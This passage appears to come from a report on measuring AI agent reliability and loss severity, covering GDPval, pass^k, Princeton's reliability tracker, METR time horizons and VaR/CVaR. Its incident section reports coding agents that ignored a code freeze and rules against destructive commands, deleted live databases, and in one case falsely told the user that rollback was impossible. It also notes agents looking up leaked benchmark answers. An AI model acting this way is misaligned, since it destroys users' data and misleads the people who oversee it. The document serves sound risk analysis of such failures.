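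The share of failures that are serious may be very different in real use. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes from three AI medical scribes already in use and found a verified failure in about a third of them. Of 617 findings graded for severity, 476 (77%) were critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's treatment or safety. That share isn't comparable with GDPval's 3%, because the researchers had first filtered out findings that seemed unimportant. Still, a firm using AI for medical notes would be unwise to assume that only 3% of the AI's failures are serious.

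### Newer models

Win rates have risen sharply since the severity study. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons, but it gave no severity ratings for the other 15.1%. If human and review costs stayed the same, the saving before the model's fee would be about $220 a task, four times the GPT-5 figure.

The break-even loss depends on how often catastrophic failures now occur, which can't be determined from GPT-5.5's win rate. If they still make up 3% of losing work, they occur in about 0.45% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 would still save money with losses of up to about $49,000 per failure, even if review missed them all. But if the improvement came entirely from turning mediocre work into good work, catastrophic failures would still occur in 1.8% of tasks, and the break-even loss would be about $12,400.

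Later announcements are less useful for this estimate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports scores on a variant called GDPval-AA v2 as Elo ratings, which rank models against one another. The flagship model scored 1,747.8 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,759.6. These ratings don't fit the cost formula, which needs the rate at which a model's work matches or beats a professional's. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

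OpenAI's economists still use GDPval to study demand. They compared 19 types of business department and found that those where GPT-5.6 had improved more on the benchmark tended to shift more of their use to the most capable models, although the correlation was only 0.34 (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months*, 2026). If firms also check less of the work as win rates rise, m will rise and a smaller loss will cancel the saving.

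## What recorded incidents show about the size of losses

Recorded incidents are better evidence of real losses than GDPval's severity ratings, which were predictions. In three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, an agent deleted its user's live data with no attacker involved. The evidence for a fourth case is a Reddit post that has been deleted. A fifth case, which the press first blamed on an agent, probably didn't involve one.

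### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent could change the live database because Replit then used a single database for both testing and live data. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning no changes, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

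The agent then told Lemkin that rolling back the database would not restore the data. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

The size of the loss is unclear. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* puts it at around 100 hours of work, but SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time Lemkin had spent building before the deletion, so the 100 hours may include work that survived. At an assumed $100 an hour, losing all of it would be a $10,000 loss, but the loss was much smaller if most of the work survived. Lemkin had estimated that the project would cost about $8,000 a month at his rate of use, according to CPO Magazine, and Replit offered him a refund.

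### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes what happened when he used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to help move a small website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Against the agent's advice, he put the site in the same setup as DataTalks.Club's live course platform to save $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev managed the setup with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers and databases and keeps a list, called a state file, of everything it manages. He had just changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the setup as empty and started creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove them. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer, and the agent replaced the current state file with the one from that folder, which listed the live platform. When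 its first method of deleting the duplicates stopped working, the agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deleted everything on the list.

The deletion included the servers, the network and a database holding two and a half years of student work. One table in the database had 1,943,200 rows. The automatic backups disappeared too, but AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

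The lasting cost to Grigorev was a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. If that bill is above $100 a month, the increase is more than the $10 he had hoped to save. Fortune (2026) attributes the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop, while Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run commands he should have reviewed.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor. Cursor belongs to another company, so a count of incidents by company needs to distinguish that company from Anthropic.

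The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

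At first, Crane could recover only a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane published his account before he knew whether Railway could recover the rest. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company later restored all the data. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway also kept separate off-site copies for disasters. The two companies disagree about whether Crane could have created a more limited token, but they agree that this one allowed far more than its purpose required.

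Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The confession is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is true. The deletion request, which both companies published, is much stronger evidence of what the agent did.

### The 48,218 files and the television edit

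In September 2026 a developer claimed on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* notes that the post is no longer available, so the case remains an allegation.

The technical details are at least plausible. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had given the agent 11 repair jobs and told it to work on copies. The first ten went well, but the last required rebuilding a test copy containing 614 folders that were really links to live files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the links and deleted what it found. It also damaged the project's local Git repository, which held the saved versions needed for recovery. There is no reliable figure for the loss.

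If the account is true and the jobs were priced equally, the agent's score on an earnings metric would be ten-elevenths of the maximum even if it was paid nothing for the last job.

The television case has weaker support, because the broadcaster, TV4, later investigated and found human error, with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet had cited unnamed sources who blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated the allegation, and *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) gave Aftonbladet's estimate of hundreds of days of lost work. The raw footage survived, but a backup had failed, so the series needed a new edit and its premiere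 moved from November to 2027.

TV4's finding comes from its own investigation, but it is better evidence than unnamed sources. Although the case doesn't belong in a count of agent failures, it shows how expensive a deletion by a person or an agent can be when a backup fails.

### Why the price of a task says little about the loss

| Case | Known value of the task | Data destroyed | Loss after recovery |
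|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | About $8,000 a month in estimated project costs | About 2,400 records | Up to 100 hours of work |
| DataTalks.Club | $5–10 a month saved by sharing a setup | 2.5 years of student work | 24 hours offline and a 10% higher AWS bill |
| PocketOS | Routine job, no price given | Live database and its usual backups | A 30-hour outage and emergency work for rental firms |
| 48,218 files (alleged) | One of 11 repair jobs, no price given | Live files and their saved versions | Unknown |

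The $5–10 is the monthly saving that led Grigorev to expose the course platform, not the price of his migration. It shows how small the benefit of a risky choice can be compared with what it puts at risk. If each row in that one table were worth one cent, the table would be worth $19,432, or more than 160 years of savings at $10 a month.

A simple formula shows what determines the loss from a deletion:

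L = V × (1 − r) + D × t

V is the value of the deleted data, r is the share of that value the owner recovers, D is the cost of each hour offline and t is the number of hours offline. The formula doesn't include the price of the task. Suppose an agent deletes a client's $100,000 database and the client is offline for 24 hours at $200 an hour.

| Backup | Value recovered | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | $4,800 |
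| Three months old | 90% | $14,800 |
| None | 0% | $104,800 |

The same mistake costs about 22 times as much without a backup as with a complete one. The 90% figure is based on the assumption that the database holds 30 months of equally valuable records. At PocketOS, the missing three months included the bookings that customers were arriving to collect, so those records were probably worth far more than a tenth of the total. The formula also leaves out repair work and harm to third parties.

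The price of a task could still indirectly affect the size of losses if clients give agents wider access for expensive jobs. Difficulty may matter too, though perhaps more for how often agents fail than for how severe the failures are. In all three confirmed cases, the agent deleted the data after running into an obstacle: empty query results, a deletion method that stopped working or mismatched credentials. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially since they became known because they went badly.

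In each incident, the separation between test and live data also failed. Lemkin didn't know that his test and live databases were the same, Grigorev's old state file listed the live platform, and Crane's token worked outside the test environment. Instructions gave little protection, since Replit's agent ignored the code freeze and PocketOS's agent broke its rules against destructive commands. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev argues that limiting what an agent can reach matters more than blocking every dangerous command.

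The three owners recovered their data partly by luck. Lemkin used a rollback that the agent had told him was impossible, and Grigorev and Crane relied on their hosting companies to find or restore copies that the two men couldn't reach themselves. The final losses were therefore much smaller than the first reports suggested, but they are a poor guide to what the same deletion would cost a firm with no recoverable copy.

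### What incident collections can support

A single confirmed case shows that a kind of loss can happen. Collections of cases can also show how it happens and give a minimum number of occurrences. They can't give a rate, because they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

Cyera, which sells data security products, counts 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. The rate would be one in 53,000 if these came from 10 million runs, or one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. If only one harmful failure in 100 became public, the true number of failures would be 18,800. No evidence supports any of these assumptions, so a client can't use the count to judge whether an agent is as dangerous as agent B, which destroys data in 2 of every 1,000 jobs, or thousands of times safer.

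Cyera's count of 188 cases needs checking before anyone relies on it. Cyera started with 7,246 records from incident databases, news reports and other sources, used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group them, and then reviewed them by hand. The 188 cases are 2.6% of those records, but that percentage doesn't measure how often agents fail. Cyera also refers to 344 verified cases, and it doesn't matter only for the total, because its 65 deletions would be 35% of 188 cases but 19% of 344. One of its examples, an exposure of customer records at Sears, involved misconfigured storage or access controls rather than a harmful action by an agent.

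The sources also overlap. The PocketOS deletion appears as Incident 1469 in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing and also in the OECD's incident monitor. Cyera drew on both, so it had to recognize such duplicates to avoid counting one deletion twice.

An incident can be counted correctly but recorded with the wrong loss. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes Grigorev as having lost the data, although AWS had restored it more than a week before the entry's date. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although that database was also recovered. Anyone estimating severity from these summaries would count both losses as permanent.

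General incident collections also cover much more than agents. In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database featured a man accused of making sexual deepfakes and police officers who had misused license-plate readers. A rise in the database's total could have nothing to do with agents. Even a rise in agent incidents might only mean more people were using agents or journalists had become more interested in them.

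Incident collections are much more likely to include dramatic failures than quiet ones. Grigorev's website went down and Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but a wrong value in a financial model may go unnoticed for years, and whoever finds it may not know that an agent put it there. Cyera acknowledges that its sources favor dramatic public incidents and almost certainly undercount failures that leave no trace. Quiet errors could cost more in total than deletions, and these collections would barely show it.

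Dollar figures are rare even for dramatic cases. Cyera mentions a $47,000 incident when it recommends spending limits, and Crane mentions a $57,000 deletion without naming the victim. Both figures still need to be traced to whoever bore the loss. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane didn't publish totals for their own losses, so a firm that needs a value for L has to estimate it from what its own agent can reach and how much of that the firm could restore.

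## How to measure whether an agent is reliable

A firm that has estimated what an agent could destroy still needs to know how often the agent fails, and whether it fails on the same jobs each time. The firm can learn this from repeated tests, but not from incident reports. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and railway signals have measured failure for decades, and their methods show that a test should record how often a system fails, in which ways and with what consequences.

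### How engineers describe failure

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a set time under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who tested 15 models, argue that this definition doesn't yet apply to agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so what counts as a failure is unclear. Nobody can list every request, tool and web page that an agent will encounter, and its working conditions shift as software and data change. An agent's failure rate therefore applies only to the tasks and conditions of the test.

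Engineers can describe failures before they know the rates. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through a system step by step and write down how each step could fail, what would follow and what would catch it. Many versions rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings into a risk priority number. Here are two lines with invented ratings, for an agent that tidies a client's customer list:

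| Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent overlooks some duplicates | Someone repeats the job | 3 | 6 | 4 | 72 |
| Agent deletes the live list | Client loses its records | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

The product of the ratings ranks a few overlooked duplicates above a lost database. In 2019, the American and German car industries' joint FMEA handbook replaced this product with a table that gives severity the most weight. Listing possible failures is useful even without rating them. At PocketOS, the list might have included a token that worked outside the test environment.

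In 1981, the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? They warned against multiplying probability by consequence, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same product. Instead, they sorted the scenarios by severity and plotted, for each size of loss, the probability of losing at least that much. Agent B destroys a $100,000 database in 2 of every 1,000 jobs, and the altered B ruins $500 worth of files in 400 of every 1,000. Both lose an average of $200 a job, but only the original B can cause a loss of $10,000 or more, with a 0.2% chance per job.

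IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels that limit how often a protective function may fail. Level 4 is the strictest. For a level 4 function that has to act no more than once a year, the average probability of failing dangerously when needed ranges from 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴. For one that acts more often or continuously, the range is from 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Rabanser and colleagues give the level 4 requirement as a probability below 10⁻⁵, but the upper limit in the standard is 10⁻⁴.

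These levels apply to a safeguard, such as a check that blocks deletions, not to the agent itself. Suppose B does 500 jobs a year and tries to destroy a database in one of them. Without a safeguard, a client would lose a database every year on average. With a safeguard that barely met level 4, a deletion would get through about once in 10,000 years.

### Repeated attempts and pass^k

Two agents each complete 90% of a set of tasks. One is erratic, with an independent 90% chance on every task at every attempt. The other is steady: it always solves the same 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest. The chance of solving a task in every one of several attempts, averaged over the tasks, separates them:

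| Attempts | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 90% |

This measure is pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where the same request arrives repeatedly. Programmers had been using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. By that measure the erratic agent is better, with a pass@8 of almost 100% compared with 90% for the other agent. Pass@k makes sense for code if automated tests can pick out the version that works, but an airline can't make eight attempts at a customer's refund and keep only the correct one.

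To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and averages this ratio over the tasks:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the c successful runs, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, and over many tasks squaring overestimates pass^2. Estimating pass^k requires at least k runs of each task, so five runs are too few to estimate pass^8.

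In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the agent responds using database tools and a written policy. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A run passes if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent has told the customer everything required. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, passed about 61% of retail runs, but its pass^8, the average chance of passing a task in all of eight runs, was only about 25%. Pass^8 would have been 2% if every run had an independent 61% chance of passing, and 61% if the model always passed the same tasks and always failed the rest. The actual result falls between these because the model solved some tasks almost every time and others only some of the time.

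It is hard to compare pass^k between agents with different completion rates, because a less accurate agent scores lower even if it is equally consistent. To adjust for this, *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the completion rate. On this measure, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.81.

None of these figures measures how severe a failure is. τ-bench gives the same score, zero, to an agent that refunds nothing and one that refunds the wrong order. It can even pass an agent that takes a harmful shortcut. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still leave the database in the expected state.

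### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues combine twelve measures into four dimensions. The main formulas are:

| Dimension | What it measures | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives faults, new formats and new wording | Accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
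| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations |

Here p is the share of successful runs on a task, c is the agent's stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money from run to run. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability.

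The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They answered 165 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also handled the 26 airline requests from τ-bench that had no known errors. The researchers ran each task five times and, where possible, set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Agents in normal use often run at higher temperatures and may be less consistent.

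In further runs, the researchers reworded each instruction in five ways, altered date formats and field names, and made some tool calls fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records of the runs for broken rules, although it is older than nearly all of the models it judged.

For the final version, the group also stopped agents from looking up the answers to GAIA. Looking up answers can make an agent look both accurate and consistent. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, describes three leaks: an answer file in a folder the agent could open, the benchmark's name in file paths, and copies of the answers online.

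The final version corrects the consistency formula too. In the preprint, any task with mixed results scored 0, whether the agent succeeded in four of five runs or only three. Under the corrected formula, five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, based on the old formula.

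With only five runs per task, an erratic agent can often look steady. The one in the pass^k example would succeed in all five runs on 59% of tasks. Its expected score from five runs is 0.71, but the formula would give 0.64 using its true success rate.

### Results by dimension

The tracker's leaderboard shows these ranges across the 15 agents:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
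| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

An agent's consistency score would be 0.87 if its five runs agreed on 80% of the tasks and split four to one on the rest, and 0.55 if they agreed on only 30%. The score doesn't measure the agent's success rate. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, because failing the same task every time also raises the score.

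Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem, so its runs differ more. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The order can greatly affect losses. An agent that deletes a file before backing it up takes the same kinds of action as one that makes the backup first, but it could lose the data.

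**Robustness.** Most agents coped well with technical faults, and 12 of the 15 scored 0.95 or more. The test was mild, though. It triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but according to the paper's pseudocode, the testing software then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent saw an error only if all three retries failed:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

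That is about 2% of calls. In a task with ten calls, an agent had roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing even one error.

The fault score also counts only completed tasks. In the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, the agents met an obstacle and then deleted live data. To catch that behavior, a tester would have to check what the agent did after the fault as well as whether it finished the task.

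Rewording the requests lowered accuracy more. An agent with 80% accuracy and a score of 0.80 on this measure would complete only 64% of tasks when users phrased the same requests differently. The drops were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because an agent that misreads a question can search the web for anything, while an airline's booking tools allow only a few actions.

**Predictability.** Newer models, especially Anthropic's, are better at estimating their overall success rate. They are much less good at telling which runs have failed. The agent with the highest accuracy on the leaderboard (80.0%) scored 0.54 on that measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

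A firm that can't review every run needs an agent whose confidence shows which runs are likely to have failed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of runs and reports 70% confidence in every one. Its confidence is right on average, but it doesn't help the firm choose which 30% to check. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than random at distinguishing failed runs from successful ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

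**Safety.** Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, even among the newest models.

The slow progress in overall reliability was clearest on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The scales somewhat exaggerate the gap between reliability and accuracy, because even a very inaccurate agent can score well on consistency and robustness. It is fairer to compare how far each falls short of a perfect score. Between the worst and best agents on the leaderboard, the error rate falls from 83.3% to 20.0%, a factor of 4.2, while the shortfall in reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4. Reliability still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest. The newest of the 15 models dates from May 2026, so later ones may differ.

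### A safety score that is still an average

The safety score depends on how the researchers weight severity. GPT-4o rates each error from 0 to 10, and the researchers convert the rating into a weight:

| GPT-4o's rating | Weight | Examples from GPT-4o's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 5.5 | 0.25 | Wrong output, repeated failures |
| Above 5.5, up to 8 | 0.5 | Exposed personal data, security problems |
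| Above 8 | 1 | Destructive operations, data loss |

The heaviest weight is only four times the lightest, but a destroyed database can easily cost at least 1,000 times as much as a wrong output.

Suppose agent C makes a minor error in 8% of tasks and agent D destroys a database in 2%. The safety score weights a minor error at 0.25 and a destroyed database at 1, so both agents score 0.98 (1 − 0.08 × 0.25 for C and 1 − 0.02 × 1 for D). But if a minor error costs $50 and a destroyed database costs $100,000, C's errors cost an average of $4 a task and D's cost $2,000.

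Better weights would not solve the whole problem. The probability of a violation times the average severity of violations equals the average severity over all tasks, with clean tasks counted as zero. Even with weights in dollars, this average would be the same for both versions of agent B. Rabanser and colleagues cite Kaplan and Garrick for the product, but Kaplan and Garrick warned against reducing risk to such a product.

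If the original B breaks no rules except in the 2 jobs per 1,000 in which it destroys data, its safety score is 0.998. The tracker rounds to two decimal places, so B would appear as 1.00, the same as the harmless agent A. B would probably not destroy any data in a test of 26 tasks with five runs each.

Two real agents on the leaderboard show the same loss of information. Both have a compliance score of 0.96 and a safety score of 0.98, but their harm scores, which are 1 minus the average severity of violations, are 0.71 and 0.45. On the researchers' scale, the second agent's violations are nearly twice as severe on average as the first's, and the combined score doesn't show this difference.

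The harm score can get worse as an agent improves. An agent with ten minor violations and one severe one has an average severity of 0.32, which gives a harm score of 0.68. If a new version removes nine of the minor violations but keeps the severe one, the average severity rises to 0.63 and the harm score falls to about 0.38, even though the new version is plainly safer. A reader therefore needs the compliance score alongside the harm score, and preferably the number of violations at each level of severity, which the paper also charts for τ-bench.

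Rabanser and colleagues write that most violations were of low to moderate severity. But in the tracker, 10 of the 15 agents have harm scores of 0.50 or lower, so their average violation is scored as at least as severe as exposing personal data.

The researchers leave safety out of the overall score so that averaging doesn't hide rare disasters, and they treat it as a hard constraint that must not deteriorate. This prevents a good consistency score from offsetting a bad safety score, but the safety score itself still contains an average that can hide those disasters. A measure of the worst cases, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), would need the severity of each failure.

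### Could better agents make reliability redundant?

Two equally accurate agents can differ in how predictably they fail. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this difference would disappear if agents became perfect, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. But they call this irrelevant in practice, because today's agents are far from perfect and researchers keep devising harder benchmarks.

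The point about harder benchmarks is weaker than the rest. A firm's bookkeeping doesn't get more difficult because someone publishes a new test, so an agent could become nearly perfect at the jobs that firm needs. The objection then has real force for consistency, but much less for severity:

| Completion rate | pass^8, erratic agent | pass^8, steady agent | Expected loss per job if every failure costs $100,000 |
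|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 90% | $10,000 |
| 99% | 92% | 99% | $1,000 |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% | $100 |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.999% | $1 |

When an agent completes 99.9% of jobs, it hardly matters whether it is erratic or steady. But if a job pays $200 and every failure destroys a $100,000 database, an agent that completes 99.8% of jobs still loses an average of 40 cents per job.

In *New Paper*, their essay on the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that autonomous work with high stakes needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being a concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect slower progress because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their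 data can't settle whether they are right. The accuracy a firm needs also depends on how much it could lose, so an agent that can only waste a $200 fee may be worth using at 60%.

### From 50% to 80% success

An agent that is dependable on short tasks can still fail at most long ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with time horizons. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent attempts more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, six times each. METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length and reads off the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

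Raising the threshold shortens the horizon dramatically:

| Estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

The GPT-5 figures come from METR's report on that model, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). They are consistent with METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated task length differently and found a smaller drop for leading models, from about two hours at 50% to 40 minutes at 80%.

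The ratio of 14 for Opus 4.6 is less certain. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a revised 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test has few tasks that long. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

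METR's November 2026 update to the test, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, uses tasks that take people much longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly at work that a computer can check but did worse at work that requires judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

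Measurements of how long tasks take humans are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double barely changed in any version of the analysis. Horizons are therefore better for tracking progress than for deciding whether to give an agent a particular three-hour job.

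An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^8 on such tasks would be about 33%. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would be 0.4%.

The right threshold depends on what a failure costs. If a job pays a fee F only when it succeeds, and a failure causes an average loss L, the job breaks even at a success rate p where

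L / F = p / (1 − p)

| Success rate | Average loss per failure at which the job breaks even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 times the fee |
| 80% | 4 times the fee |
| 99% | 99 times the fee |
| 99.8% | 499 times the fee |

The 50% horizon suits work in which a failure costs about as much as the job pays. Even the 80% horizon is too lenient for a $200 job if failures cost more than $800 on average.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A rough extrapolation is possible because METR's curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so the distance from 50% to 99% is 3.3 times the distance from 50% to 80%. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.5 times its 80% horizon, so its 99% horizon would be its 50% horizon divided by about 280 (5.5 to the power of 3.3), or about 30 seconds. For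 Opus 4.6, the February figures give about 9 seconds, although its 50% horizon was six times as long as GPT-5's. Small changes to the curve would alter both extrapolations a great deal, but they illustrate why *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, treats the whole curve as a more complete summary than the 50% point.

A horizon also applies only to the kind of work METR tested. METR (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. A firm that wants an agent to click through a client's live booking system can't rely on a horizon measured on coding tasks.

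## How to choose a measure of severe losses

Analysts can measure an agent's potential losses in several ways, and two of these measures can rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders. In the formulas below, L is the loss on one job and s is the tail share, the fraction of all cases, counting from the worst, that someone wants to examine. A tail share of 5% corresponds to the 95% VaR or the 95% CVaR.

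| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | E(L) | How much does a job lose on average? |
| Maximum observed loss | max(L₁, …, Lₙ) | What was the largest loss in n test runs? |
| Exceedance curve | P(L > x), for every amount x | How often does a loss pass x? |
| Value at risk, VaR(s) | Smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ s | What is the smallest loss among the worst share s of jobs? |
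| Conditional value at risk, CVaR(s) | (1/s) × ∫₀ˢ VaR(u) du | What is the average loss among the worst share s of jobs? |

The last two questions follow Acerbi and Tasche's *Expected Shortfall* (2001), whose title is their preferred name for CVaR. The two versions of agent B from the opening example show how much the answers can differ. The original destroys a $100,000 database in 0.2% of jobs, and the altered version ruins $500 worth of files in 40% of jobs.

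| Loss per job | Original B | Altered B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $200 | $200 |
| Chance of losing more than $10,000 | 0.2% | 0% |
| 95% VaR | $0 | $500 |
| 99% VaR | $0 | $500 |
| 99.9% VaR | $100,000 | $500 |
| 95% CVaR | $4,000 | $500 |
| 99% CVaR | $20,000 | $500 |
| 99.9% CVaR | $100,000 | $500 |

The original B destroys a database in 0.2% of jobs. Its worst 5% of jobs are those and another 4.8% in which nothing goes wrong, so its 95% VaR, the smallest loss in that 5%, is zero. Its 99% VaR is also zero, and would be even if each database were worth $10 million. A buyer who compared the agents by either measure would conclude that B, which destroys databases, was safer.

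The maximum observed loss has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the length of the test. In a test of 100 jobs, the original B has an 82% chance of destroying nothing, which would make its maximum observed loss zero. Even in 1,000 jobs the chance is about 14%. Extending a test can raise the maximum but never lower it, so an agent tested thoroughly may look worse than one tested briefly. The maximum shows that a loss of that size can happen, but later losses could be larger.

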